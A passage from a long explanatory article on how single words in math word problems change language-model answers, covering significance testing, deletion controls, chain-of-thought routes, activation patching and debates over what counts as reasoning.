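This is well above 3.84, the cutoff at the 5% level. The exact version of the test, which is more suitable for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.008. An unpaired test comparing 70% with 58% would give a p-value of about 0.07, so it would not detect the effect at the 5% level.

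McNemar's test detects a change in accuracy, but an edit can change many answers without changing accuracy. Tran describes an edit that swaps easily confused words in multiple-choice science questions. Average accuracy barely moved, but about fifty of each model's answers changed. If about half went from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, McNemar's test would not detect a change. A tester can judge whether fifty is a lot by counting how many answers change when the model runs the same text twice.

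#### Testing many words

Testing every word makes false alarms likely. At the 5% significance level, each word that has no effect still has a 5% chance of appearing to have one. If a problem has 40 such words, the expected number of false alarms is 40 × 0.05 = 2.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each word needs a p-value below 0.05/40 = 0.00125. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. For a first search, the Benjamini-Hochberg method may be more useful. It allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the words it flags.

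Even after a correction, the largest effect in a search is probably an overestimate. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time whichever word is missing, and a tester runs each of 40 versions 20 times. The lowest-scoring version will typically score only about 60%, by chance. In new runs, that version should score around 80%.

GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to about 0% when "hard" was removed, a drop too large for any of this to explain. But statistics can't show whether the missing "hard" or the leftover "-working" caused the drop.

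### A test protocol

Each control in the table addresses a different fault. The examples show how to test whether a model depends on "now" in Emma's problem.

| Control | Example | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the unchanged problem | Another 100 runs of the original text | Random variation, or a change in the service between runs |
| Remove a matched random word | Delete "then" | Disturbance that any similar deletion would cause |
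| Use two removal methods | Delete "now", then restore it and block attention to it | Side effects of one method, such as shifted positions |
| Make a fluent replacement | Change "now" to "altogether" | Damage from an unnatural sentence |
| Have people solve the edited problem | Two people answer without seeing the original | An edit that changes the correct answer or makes the problem unclear |
| Test a held-out set of problems | Delete "now" from problems not used in the search | False alarms and overestimates from testing many words |

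The matched word should resemble "now" in length, type and position, but the problem should be solvable without it. "Then" is a reasonable match, though it comes earlier in the text. Several matched words are better than one, because any single word may have an unusual effect. If deleting "now" lowers accuracy by 20 points and deleting matched words lowers it by 18 on average, there is little reason to think "now" matters more than the others.

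The tester can't block attention in a closed model, so the second method has to be a placeholder. If deletion and the placeholder give different results, the method is probably responsible for part of the effect. Matching results are less conclusive because both methods leave unusual text, so the fluent replacement helps. If accuracy falls when "now" is deleted but recovers when "altogether" replaces it, the model probably didn't depend on "now" itself. In the GPT-5.2 query, replacing "hard-working" with "diligent" would help separate the meaning of the word from the effect of the fragment.

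People should check the answers because automatic checks of meaning can fail. Tran had Llama-3.3-70B judge whether edited texts kept their meaning, and it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France". For arithmetic, the checkers should solve the problems instead of judging whether two versions look equivalent. They would then also catch swapped digits and deleted words such as "twice", which leave the problem readable but change its answer.

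The tester should set the held-out problems aside before the search and use them only once, after choosing the word, the removal method and the statistical test. If the claim is about one word in one problem, the tester can use new runs of that problem instead of the held-out set, but the result then applies only to that problem.

The full protocol uses six versions to test one word in one problem: the original, its rerun, two removals, one replacement and one matched deletion. At 100 runs each, that is 600 runs, about a tenth of the 6,100 needed to test every token in a 60-token query. A practical approach is therefore to search with fewer runs and apply the full protocol only to the words that stand out.

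## How does a word in the question reach the answer?

Even a well-controlled deletion test doesn't show how a word affected the answer. When a model writes out its working, a word in the question can influence the final answer by two routes. The model can take information from the question as it writes the answer (the direct route), or it can first write that information into its chain of thought and use it from there (the written route). A tester who overlooks the written route may wrongly conclude that a needed word had no effect.

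### The direct and written routes

Suppose a model writes this working for Emma's problem:

"Emma gives away 6 apples, so she has 12 − 6 = 6. She buys 2 × 6 = 12 more. That makes 6 + 12 = 18."

If a tester now deletes "6" from the question and asks for the final answer, the model will probably still answer 18, because both the 6 and the total are in the working. This doesn't mean that the model could have solved the problem without the "6". It had already copied the number and no longer needed the original. The result depends on when the tester makes the edit and where:

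| Edit | What the model has when it answers | What a changed answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "6" from the question, then have the model write new working | Incomplete question, new working | The "6" mattered by at least one route |
| Keep the old working, then delete "6" from the question | Incomplete question, old working | The direct route mattered |
| Keep the question, then change a number in the working | Complete question, altered working | The written route mattered |

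With an open-weight model, the tester can also block the direct route from question to answer by preventing the answer tokens from attending to the question. *CASE* (2026) proves that if the answer tokens are prevented from attending to an instruction in every layer, the instruction can affect them only through the working and any earlier answer tokens. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a more targeted version, which blocks attention to one earlier part of the question or working and measures the effect on a later token.

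Deleting a word and blocking attention to it can give different results. If the tester deletes "6" from the question and reruns the model on the shortened question and the old working, the model never processes the original "6". If the tester only blocks the answer's attention to "6", the model has already stored keys and values for the working while the question was complete. These keys and values may contain information about the question that the written working doesn't state.

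The direct route is usually weak without working. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on problems from the GSM-Symbolic templates. The model solved 95.0% when it wrote out its working but only 24.1% when it had to answer immediately. The direct route could still contribute when the model writes out its working, for example by letting it check a copied number.

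### Shuffling the working

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, tested what three small models take from a finished solution. Liu gave each model a GSM8K problem and an altered solution, added the marker that comes before the final answer, and let the model complete it. To measure the effect of shuffling, Liu calculated how much of the benefit of the working survived:

retention = (accuracy with shuffled working − accuracy with no working) / (accuracy with ordered working − accuracy with no working)

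Shuffling whole steps left 68% to 87% of the benefit. Shuffling individual tokens, which breaks up the numbers, removed essentially all of it. Liu also shuffled every step except the one containing the answer, which stayed at the end. This restored 99% of the accuracy lost to shuffling in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 93% in Llama-3.2-1B. The position of the answer therefore mattered much more than the logical order of the steps.

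Liu then changed the numbers in the working, using problems that each model had originally solved:

| Working the model received | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Other numbers wrong, correct answer kept | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Other numbers correct, answer replaced by a wrong one | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Cut off before the answer first appears | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
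| None | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

The rows cover slightly different sets of problems, and Gemma had trouble with the test format even when the working was correct. For Qwen and Llama, wrong steps did almost no harm if the right answer was still there, but correct steps helped very little when a wrong answer followed them. The correct steps still contained usable information, since both models did better when the working stopped before the answer than when it ended with a wrong one.

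In a separate test, Liu added a wrong number after the correct answer. Qwen and Llama copied it 87% to 95% of the time when the text presented it as the answer. When the number stood alone, Qwen copied it 45% of the time and Llama 26%. Larger models copied it less often, with Qwen2.5-7B doing so in 9.5% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 4.5% to 31.7%, depending on the kind of number.

Liu also found that when the models wrote their own solutions, the final answer matched the last number in the working at least 96% of the time, and at least 90% of the time when the answer was wrong. Liu treats this as further evidence of copying, but a model that miscalculates and then correctly reports its result would produce the same match. The altered solutions are better evidence, but they show only how small models use a finished solution. Liu makes no claim about how the models produce one, and the order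 of the steps could still be essential while a model is working out the 18.

### When the answer line hides the steps

Researchers often test which steps matter by corrupting one part of the working and measuring how much accuracy drops. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found a fault in this test. Many solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 18", so corrupting the last part also changes the stated answer.

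Garcia corrupted each third of the solution separately by swapping arithmetic operations and adding one to numbers. The table shows Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM8K problems with the answer line and with a placeholder in its place.

| Part corrupted | With the answer line | Without the answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97.0% | 89.7% |
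| Final third | 21.0% | 92.0% |

With the answer line, only the final third seems to matter, since corrupting it causes a 76-point loss. Without the line, the loss is 4 points, and the middle third matters slightly more. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain because the paper gives the 76-point loss both for a sample of 100 problems and for one of 300. The placeholders could also distort the results. One of them made Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers.

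A second experiment avoids the placeholder by pairing correct and incorrect steps with correct and incorrect answer lines in every combination. Qwen 2.5-3B got 95% of problems right when the steps were wrong and the answer line was correct, but only 40% when the steps were correct and the answer line was wrong. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 98.7% and 35.3%.

Larger models seem less likely to repeat a wrong answer line when they are given correct steps. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, repeated the wrong answer on 30% of problems, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so on 1%. Qwen 2.5-7B repeated it every time, but Garcia used a more forceful wrong ending for that model, so size isn't the only difference. None of these is a current frontier model.

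Garcia also wrote 60 problems whose solutions copy the quantities from the question in their early steps and don't state the answer at the end. For Phi-3-mini, corrupting the first third of these solutions reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 3.3%, while corrupting the final third reduced it only to 70.0%. The question still contained the correct quantities, so the model apparently relied on the wrong copies in the working instead of the originals. This is fairly direct evidence for the written route, though it comes from one small model and artificial problems.

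### Single tokens in the working

Other researchers study the working one token at a time. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, score each token by how confident the model was when it wrote it, compared with the rest of the response:

score = (log-probability of the token − mean log-probability) / standard deviation

They then removed tokens from Qwen3-4B's working. In two comparisons, removing high-scoring tokens lowered accuracy by 1.5 and 1.1 points more than removing random ones. When they masked attention to the tokens instead of deleting them, the differences were 1.6 and 0.9 points. Masking leaves every token in its original position, so the similar results suggest that the differences didn't come mainly from deletion shifting the later tokens. But the effects are small and concern groups of tokens, so they don't show that the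 two methods agree about any one word.

A different test finds tokens that lead a solution astray. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, stopped a model's solution after each token, had the model finish it 64 times from there, and counted the correct answers. They call a token a cliff token if adding it lowers the success rate by more than

0.1 + 1.645 × standard error of the difference

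In one solution, a token lowered the success rate from 0.69 to 0.34. This drop of 0.35 exceeds the threshold of about 0.24, which is based on a standard error of about 0.083.

In another example, Llama-3.1-8B had to factor 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote a 7 where the 3 belonged, and most continuations from that point gave a wrong final answer. To test whether such tokens cause failures, Ko and colleagues restarted incorrect solutions just before or just after the first cliff token. On GSM1K, a newer set of problems in the style of GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 60% of the time when restarted before the token and 23% when restarted after it. They used new continuations for this comparison, so the search for the largest drops didn't produce the gap.

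A cliff token isn't always an error, and the model can recover from one. Of 358 solutions with at least one cliff token, 32.4% still ended with the correct answer. In the solution where the success rate fell to 0.34, a second cliff token lowered it from 0.44 to 0.16. Neither token was the arithmetic mistake, and the rate rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct itself.

These results suggest how an incidental word in the question could change the answer. If deleting the word makes a cliff token slightly more likely, some solutions will go wrong at that point even though the calculation doesn't need the word. Ko and colleagues didn't edit the questions, so this remains untested.

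### Following information through the network

The tests so far change the text or block a route, then observe the output. Other experiments track where information is as the model processes the text. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the token's activation, and updates it layer by layer. Only attention moves information between tokens. Each layer does this through several attention heads, each with its own weights and values.

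If the "6" in Emma's problem affects the answer, at least one head must have carried information from it to a later token. Activation patching can show where that happened. For example, a tester can compare Emma's problem with the version in which "half" replaces "twice":

1. Run the model on the "twice" version and save the activation of one token at one layer.
2. Run the model on the "half" version, but insert the saved activation at the same place.
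3. Measure how far the output moves from 9 toward 18.

The usual score is

patching effect = [log P(18) after patching − log P(18) for "half"] / [log P(18) for "twice" − log P(18) for "half"]

Suppose the log-probability of 18 is −5.0 for "half", −0.1 for "twice" and −1.1 after patching. The effect is 3.9/4.9 = 0.80, so the inserted activation accounts for most of the difference between the two versions. An effect near 0 means the activation at that place had little influence on the answer, either because it lacked the information or because later steps no longer used it.

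#### Plain sums

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, studied sums that Llama-3-8B answers without working, such as one number plus two others. They restricted the network in three ways to find the least communication it needs:

- In the first 15 of its 32 layers, they replaced each token's activation with an average over many sums containing that token. The average removed all information about the other numbers in the particular sum.
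- In the next two layers, only the last token could collect information from the other tokens.
- In the remaining layers, the last token had to finish the calculation without them.

The restricted network still answered 99.5% of the three-number additions that the full model had answered correctly. So for these sums, the numbers can stay at their own positions until about halfway through the network, move to the last token in two layers, and be added there. Those two layers also mattered in the full model. When Mamidanna and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to other tokens in the earlier layer, accuracy fell sharply on every type of sum they tested.

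The restricted network also handled "The sum of A and B is" perfectly, but it failed on word problems. When John and Jane each had some cookies and the question was how many they had together, the full model was right 99.8% of the time. The restricted network solved only 0.5% of the problems the full model got right. That share was 2.0% when John gave some of his cookies to Jane. Even a two-sentence story therefore needs more communication between tokens than a plain sum, but the study doesn't identify what the additional communication is.

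#### Word problems in stages

Qu and Gomes studied word problems in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. They examined the activation just before the final answer, mostly on problems that the model had answered correctly without working. At each layer, they measured how similar the activations of different problems were. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from the activation whether a given name, operation or number belonged to the problem. These measurements suggested four stages:

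| Stage ends or begins near | What changes | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22 | Probes for names and story words fall from 78% to 53%, close to chance | The model drops the story's surface details |
| Layer 36 | Problems with different outlines become less alike | The model has chosen the operations |
| Layer 40 | Probes for the problem's numbers rise from chance to 77% | The numbers reach the answer position |
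| Layer 80 | Probes for the final answer reach 93% | The model has calculated the answer |

The probes don't directly show the choice of operations, so Qu and Gomes used patching to study that stage. They paired problems that differed by one required operation and replaced the activations of all the question's tokens in one problem with those from the other. Replacing them before layer 22 had the full effect, but by layer 36 the effect was only 0.21, evidently because the model had already extracted the relevant information from the question.

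To find when the numbers leave the question, they applied the same method to pairs of problems that differed only in their numbers. The patching effect fell from 0.62 at layer 39 to 0.26 at layer 40. When they patched the answer position instead, the effect rose from 0.12 to 0.48 between these layers, and patching only the attention output at layer 40 gave 0.32. These results indicate that attention carries many of the numbers to the answer position at about layer 40. The same sequence appeared in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B, but the numbers arrived about three quarters of the way through those networks instead of halfway.

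Qu and Gomes then used the stages to study irrelevant clauses. They wrote new distracting clauses for the GSM-Symbolic problems, along with two kinds of matched filler. One kind had the same number in a neutral description, and the other had no digits. The table shows the change in accuracy when the models wrote out their working.

| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
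| Filler without digits | −1.0 points | −0.3 points | −0.5 points |
| Filler with the same number | −5.2 points | −7.6 points | −2.1 points |
| Distracting clause | −17.1 points | −30.3 points | −15.6 points |

Extra text alone barely lowered accuracy, and an unused number lowered it somewhat more. Most of the drop came from clauses that made the number seem relevant. The researchers checked only a sample of the finished problems by hand, so some of those clauses may have been ambiguous. Critics raised the same objection to the 2024 test.

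Qu and Gomes used patching to locate the failure in the stage where the model chooses its operations. They took a problem that Llama got wrong and replaced the question's activations with those from the problem's matched filler version. The effect was complete up to layer 22 but only 0.10 by layer 36. They also identified 134 attention heads that seemed to push the model away from the distracting clause. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the wrong answers, while doubling the output of random heads corrected 19%.

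That gap supports the claim that these layers are involved, but the labels for the heads are less certain, because doubling the heads that seemed to push the model toward the distraction also corrected 33% of the errors. A head that pushes the model toward the distracting clause at one point in a solution may help at others.

#### Patching the flips in smaller models

For each of three models, Han and colleagues patched 60 problems that the model got wrong after a change of name or number format. They replaced the activations of the changed tokens with those from the original problem, one layer at a time. This restored the correct answer in 43 cases for Llama-3-8B, 3 for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that Llama's failures pass through a few specific layers, while those of the other two models are spread across the network.

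The near-zero results are hard to explain that way. If an edit changes only a name and the two names have the same number of tokens, patching every changed token at the very start of the network turns the edited problem back into the original. The correct answer should return in almost every case, no matter how widely the effect spreads later. The low recovery in Mistral and Qwen may therefore come from how the researchers aligned the texts or chose the tokens to patch.

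Some of the successes may also be misleading, because trying many layers gives a model many chances to land on the right answer. In another of their tests, switching off one component at a time in Qwen made 29 of the 60 answers correct at some layer, even though this gave the model no information from the original problem. A control that inserts activations from an unrelated problem would show how many of Llama's 43 recoveries happen for this reason.

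### Can attention or gradient scores replace deletion?

Testing words by deletion takes a separate run of the model for each word, while a single run gives the attention weights for all of them. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) describes two ways to turn these weights into a score for each token. The first adds up the attention the token receives from the answer across all layers and heads. The second, attention rollout, combines the weights from successive layers to estimate how much the token contributes to the answer through the tokens in between.

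A head's weights alone don't show how much each word contributes to its output, because the output also depends on values. A word with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a word with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 3 contributes 0.3. Later layers may then cancel either contribution or leave it unused.

*Where Prefill Expert Reduction Hurts MoE Models* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3, a model that sends each token through several specialized subnetworks. The first answer token attended three times as strongly to the last token of the prompt as to the one before it. But when the researchers reduced the number of subnetworks that processed each token, the last token mattered far less than the one before it. This is only indirect evidence about arithmetic, because they tested short answers to questions about documents and weakened the processing of tokens instead of deleting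 them.

In arithmetic, attention has sometimes correctly identified the tokens a model uses. Mamidanna and colleagues found three heads that each attended mainly to a different number in the sum. After they removed most of the unimportant heads, removing a few more, including these three, reduced accuracy from 93.0% to 0.5%. But the two heads whose outputs most consistently contained the correct answer attended mainly to a marker that opens every text and contains no information about the sum. Blocking attention to that marker ruined the model's performance, so even a removal test can give a high score to a token whose content is irrelevant.

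Liu ranked attention heads by how much attention they gave to the correct answer in the working, then disabled the top five. Llama-3.2-1B lost 20 points of accuracy, while disabling five random heads had no effect. Disabling the top five heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B didn't reduce its accuracy, which collapsed only after Liu had disabled about 17. The attention scores identified a small set of important heads in one model but not in the other. This comparison covers only heads, so the scores could be more or less reliable for words.

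Gradient scores measure how the probability of the answer would respond to a very small change in a word's input. If *e*ₖ is the list of numbers that represents word *k* when it enters the network, a common score is

gradient score of word *k* = *e*ₖ · ∂ log P(18) / ∂*e*ₖ

One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the gradient score for every word. The score measures the effect of a small change to a word, which can be a poor guide to the effect of a large change such as deleting it. If a model is almost certain of 18, a slight change to "twice" may barely affect the probability of that answer, so the gradient score is close to zero even though deleting the word changes the answer to 12.

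None of these experiments compares gradient scores with deletion on word problems, so the accuracy of gradient scores there is unknown. A tester could measure it for a particular model by scoring every word in a few dozen problems both ways and comparing the rankings. Until then, attention and gradient scores are best used to choose which words to delete first in a long problem. The tester also needs to delete some low-scoring words to find important words that the scores missed.

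## Does dependence on a particular word count against reasoning?

A model's dependence on one word can count against reasoning in one sense of the term but not in another. Researchers who find that one word changes a model's answer often conclude that the model doesn't really reason, but whether that follows depends on which sense they mean.

### Three meanings of reasoning

In the strictest sense, reasoning means applying a procedure that ignores surface wording. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, turns this into a measurement. Make an edit that keeps the logic of the problem, such as a new name, and compare the model's next-token distributions before and after it, P and Q:

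TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(*w*) − Q(*w*)|

A model is approximately invariant if this distance stays below a small limit for every such edit. If an edit moves the probability of 18 from 0.9 to 0.5 and the probability of 12 from 0.1 to 0.5, the distance is 0.4. The measure works best where the model states its answer, because earlier in the response it would also count harmless changes of phrasing.

Højer argues that language models don't fit the usual definitions of reasoning, because they map a text to probabilities for the next token and nothing in their training forces them to follow logic. Højer prefers to call what they do "inference". But a model could still have learned a logical procedure. A program that extracts the equation from a word problem and solves it also maps a text to probabilities, since it gives one answer a probability of 1.

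Reasoning can also mean reaching the right answer from the right causes. In Emma's problem, 18 should come from 12 − 6 + 2 × 6, not from adding the two numbers in the text. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) take a similar view in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They hold that an algorithm that works for any sum amounts to competence at addition, even if no person would use it, but that a huge table of memorized sums doesn't, because it doesn't help with a new sum.

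In the most practical sense, reasoning means solving new problems reliably, whatever happens inside the model. Suppose a model solves 1,920 of 2,000 new problems. When the names are changed, it gets 60 of those wrong but solves 30 it had missed. McNemar's test gives (60 − 30)²/90 = 10, with a p-value of about 0.002, so the names clearly affect the answers and the model fails the strict definition. But its accuracy has only fallen from 96% to 94.5%, and most users would still call it reliable.

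A model's accuracy can also stay the same when words are changed even if it reasons poorly, as it would with random guessing. In *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models 108 yes-or-no questions about geometric figures in four versions. One version replaced words such as "triangle" with invented ones such as "marmal". Most models showed no significant change between versions, but most were also no better than a baseline of 51%, and the best reached only about 70%.

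### The token-bias argument

The best-known argument from changed words to a lack of reasoning comes from Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*. They say that a model has token bias if systematic changes to its input, which keep the logic intact, shift its output in a predictable direction. Their argument has four steps:

1. A genuine reasoner reaches the same conclusion however a problem is worded, as long as the logic is the same.
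2. It can still make slips, but these occur at random and are equally likely before and after the edit.
3. Over many problems, right answers should therefore turn wrong about as often as wrong answers turn right.
4. If one direction is significantly more common, the model isn't reasoning genuinely on that task.

Let π₁₂ be the probability that the model gets the original right and the edited version wrong, and π₂₁ the probability of the reverse. The hypothesis that the model is a genuine reasoner is π₁₂ = π₂₁. If *n*₁₂ and *n*₂₁ are the observed counts, the test statistic is

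z = (*n*₂₁ − *n*₁₂) / √(*n*₂₁ + *n*₁₂)

The square of z is McNemar's statistic.

Many of the problems imitate a famous puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. The puzzle asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second option. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy, because two things can't be more likely together than either one alone. The table shows some of the edits and their effects on nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

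| Edit | Problems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Linda" becomes "Bob" in a worked example before the problem | 500 | Accuracy fell for every model |
| A celebrity's name becomes an ordinary name | 100 | Accuracy rose significantly for every model |
| "All" and "some" give way to equivalent wording in a logic problem | 200 | Accuracy fell significantly for most models |
| The text credits its claims to known news agencies and universities | 200 | About half of the tests showed a significant effect |

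The change from "Linda" to "Bob" is good evidence that these models responded to a name that doesn't affect the logic. Other edits fit the argument less well because they make the problem easier or harder, which conflicts with the second step. For example, the models did better when the prompt named the fallacy or explained how to avoid it, but a student who does better with a hint may still be able to reason. One of the puzzles is also unclear as printed, because it asks for the fastest three of 25 horses at the start and the top five at the end.

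A statistically significant result shows that wording had some effect, but not how large the effect was or what else the model used. The paper's subtitle calls language models "Not Yet Genuine Reasoners". Its discussion makes the milder claim that they "do not always apply reasoning consistently", which the statistics support. The discussion also claims that the models rely primarily on token bias, but a test of whether two probabilities differ can't establish that.

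### The same test on later models

In *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025) applied McNemar's test to 81 logic problems in which implausible nouns had replaced the original ones without changing the logic. They compared having a model write out its working with having it translate the text into logical formulas, which a separate program used to work out whether the conclusion followed.

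| Model | Working written out: original | Working written out: new nouns | Two-part system: original | Two-part system: new nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 87.7% | 61.7% | 60.5% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 72.8% | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.6% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.9% | 90.1% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

All five models lost a significant amount of accuracy when they had to answer immediately, but only Mistral and Llama did when they wrote out their working. By the token-bias criterion, Gemma and the two Qwen models are therefore genuine reasoners when they write out their working but not when they answer immediately. This makes more sense as a finding about a way of answering than about a model. With only 81 problems, the test could also miss a real drop of a few points.

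The two-part system is the closest to the strict definition of reasoning, and its accuracy never changed significantly because its logic program treats all nouns alike. But on the original problems, it was 19 to 32 points less accurate than written working.

Newer commercial models still show a related weakness. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight models with and without a chain of thought. The models averaged 96% accuracy on 50 textbook probability exercises and 59% on 20 counterintuitive ones. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking had the best result on the counterintuitive exercises, at 84%. The models solved most of the famous paradoxes almost perfectly, but their performance fell by an average of more than 20% on disguised versions.

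One disguised problem is based on the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a player picks one of three doors, the host reveals a sheep behind another, and switching wins the car two times in three. In the new version, the player wants one of the two sheep, which a billionaire has lost. The host can't tell the sheep apart and reveals the ordinary one. The player's first choice was equally likely to be any of three things:

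- The wanted sheep. The host then has to reveal the ordinary sheep.
- The ordinary sheep. The host would then have revealed the wanted sheep, which didn't happen.
- The car. The host then reveals the ordinary sheep half the time.

The player already has the wanted sheep with probability 1/(1 + ½) = 2/3, and so should not switch. Several models recommended switching, which is the right answer to the original puzzle.

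Avena and colleagues conclude that current models "are not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners", despite their success in advanced mathematics. The Monty Hall result suggests that models can give a familiar answer even when the text calls for a different one. But this edit changes the correct answer, so it doesn't test token bias as Jiang and Xie's team defined it. The disguised text is also longer and harder to follow than the original. The researchers also caution that some stronger models recognized the source of a disguised problem, so the size of the drop is only a rough guide.

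### Three conclusions that go too far

A model can answer correctly without a needed word and still use the rest of the problem. In the spider problem, a model that fills in the deleted "8" from general knowledge still needs the rest of the text to answer 24. Changing "3" to "5" would confirm this if the answer became 40. An answer can survive a removal through inference, shortcuts or memory, and only some shortcuts and memorized answers involve ignoring the text.

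Researchers have also concluded that a model doesn't reason because changing an incidental word flipped its answer. Clarke and colleagues treat GPT-5.2's sensitivity to single tokens as a strong sign that models exploit superficial patterns. But GPT-5.2 had probably answered those queries without reasoning first, and it was much more accurate with reasoning turned on. Even if the flips show that its quick answers came from a pattern, they can't show what the model does when it works through the calculation. Some flips may not come from the wording. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025), models solved some prompts and failed others that had the same structure but different names and statements. The paper suggests that certain names may have triggered the errors, but also that the models might have answered differently if asked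 the same thing twice.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model reasons because it responds correctly to the deciding words. On CLADDER's questions about treatments, a program can be right nearly every time by comparing the outcome rates with and without the treatment and checking for "increase" or "decrease". Its answer also changes correctly when a tester swaps the verb or reverses the rates. But suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 30% to 40% in severe ones. If 80% of the people who take it are severe cases, compared with 20% of those who don't, the overall rates are

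with the drug: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%

without the drug: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%

The program would answer that the drug makes recovery less likely, even though the drug helps both groups. The program responds to every word that determines the answer in the benchmark's usual questions, but it doesn't reason about causes. Only a problem where the shortcut and the correct method give different answers reveals this.

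### Having an ability and using it reliably

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result of one test doesn't prove that a system has or lacks an ability. For example, a student can pass by cheating or fail through nerves.

Millière and Rathkopf think researchers apply this distinction unevenly, readily questioning a model's successes but often taking its failures at face value. Their paper describes three ways a model can fail at something it is able to do.

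The test may require a skill besides reasoning. For example, models often do better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones when researchers compare the probabilities the models assign to each sentence than when researchers ask them which sentence is better. Researchers have had a similar dispute over puzzles in which ABC changes to ABE and the solver has to change another string in the same way. Models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, which some took as a sign that they couldn't reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did poorly without a programming tool.

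The model may also have too little computation available, as when it has to answer without writing out its steps. Or two processes in the network may interfere with each other. Researchers have observed this in small networks trained on modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. Such a network can learn a general method for adding while the sums it memorized earlier still cause errors on new ones. Its accuracy improves once further training removes the memorized answers.

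This last case is a counterexample to the token-bias argument, because the network has a general procedure and still makes systematic errors. Something similar could happen in a word problem if the name "Linda" or a familiar story brings up a memorized answer. But none of the word-level tests has shown this in a large model.

The distinction could also let a model's defender excuse any failure by blaming some outside factor. That explanation is convincing only if the tester can name the factor, remove it and see accuracy recover. This happened with Phi-2 on the GSM-Symbolic templates, where its accuracy losses on new versions of the problems disappeared once a computer did the arithmetic.

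An ability that works only some of the time may not be enough for someone who depends on the answers. A model may well have the ability to solve each of 20 independent problems, but if it solves each with a probability of 97%, it has only a 54% chance of getting them all right (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54).

### Word problems as messages between people

The token-bias argument treats names, phrasing and context as irrelevant. Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues object in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* (2024) that people write mathematics for other people, and that their choice of wording carries information beyond the symbols.

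To test whether models pick up this information, they had GPT-4o write word problems for pairs of equations such as 4 + 3*x* = 9*x* − 2 and 9*x* − 2 = 4 + 3*x*, which both have the solution *x* = 1. GPT-4o then read each problem and wrote down its equation. It recovered the original order 52% of the time and the reverse order only 0.2% of the time, so the wording had preserved the order even though it doesn't affect the answer. However, the same model wrote and read the problems, and the experiment doesn't show that noticing the order helps anyone solve them.

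A stronger reason to read a problem as a message is that the text almost never states everything. Emma's problem doesn't specify that she buys apples rather than pears, or that she ate none along the way. A reader reaches 18 by assuming the writer would have mentioned such things. The same habit can mislead a reader when a problem includes an irrelevant detail, such as Oliver's small kiwis.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about the Linda problem. Hertwig and Gigerenzer, in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (1999), report that people give "probability" nonmathematical meanings, so an apparent error may be an intelligent guess about what the question means. Tentori and Crupi, in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again* (2011), dispute a later version of this explanation. If the explanation is right, some models that chose the "wrong" option may have read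 the question as people do. But it can't explain why changing "Linda" to "Bob" mattered, since the question means the same with either name.

The opposing view is that a solver should use the wording to find the calculation and then ignore it. "What is 5 less than 7?" and a story about seven frogs, five of which leave, both require 7 − 5. On this view, a solver that lets other cues affect the result is unreliable in the same way as a child who adds all the numbers after seeing "in total". Avena and colleagues tested one such cue by adding a user's opinion to their probability problems, with a wrong answer and a faulty justification that another model had produced. Performance fell by an average of 34%, although an opinion doesn't change a probability.

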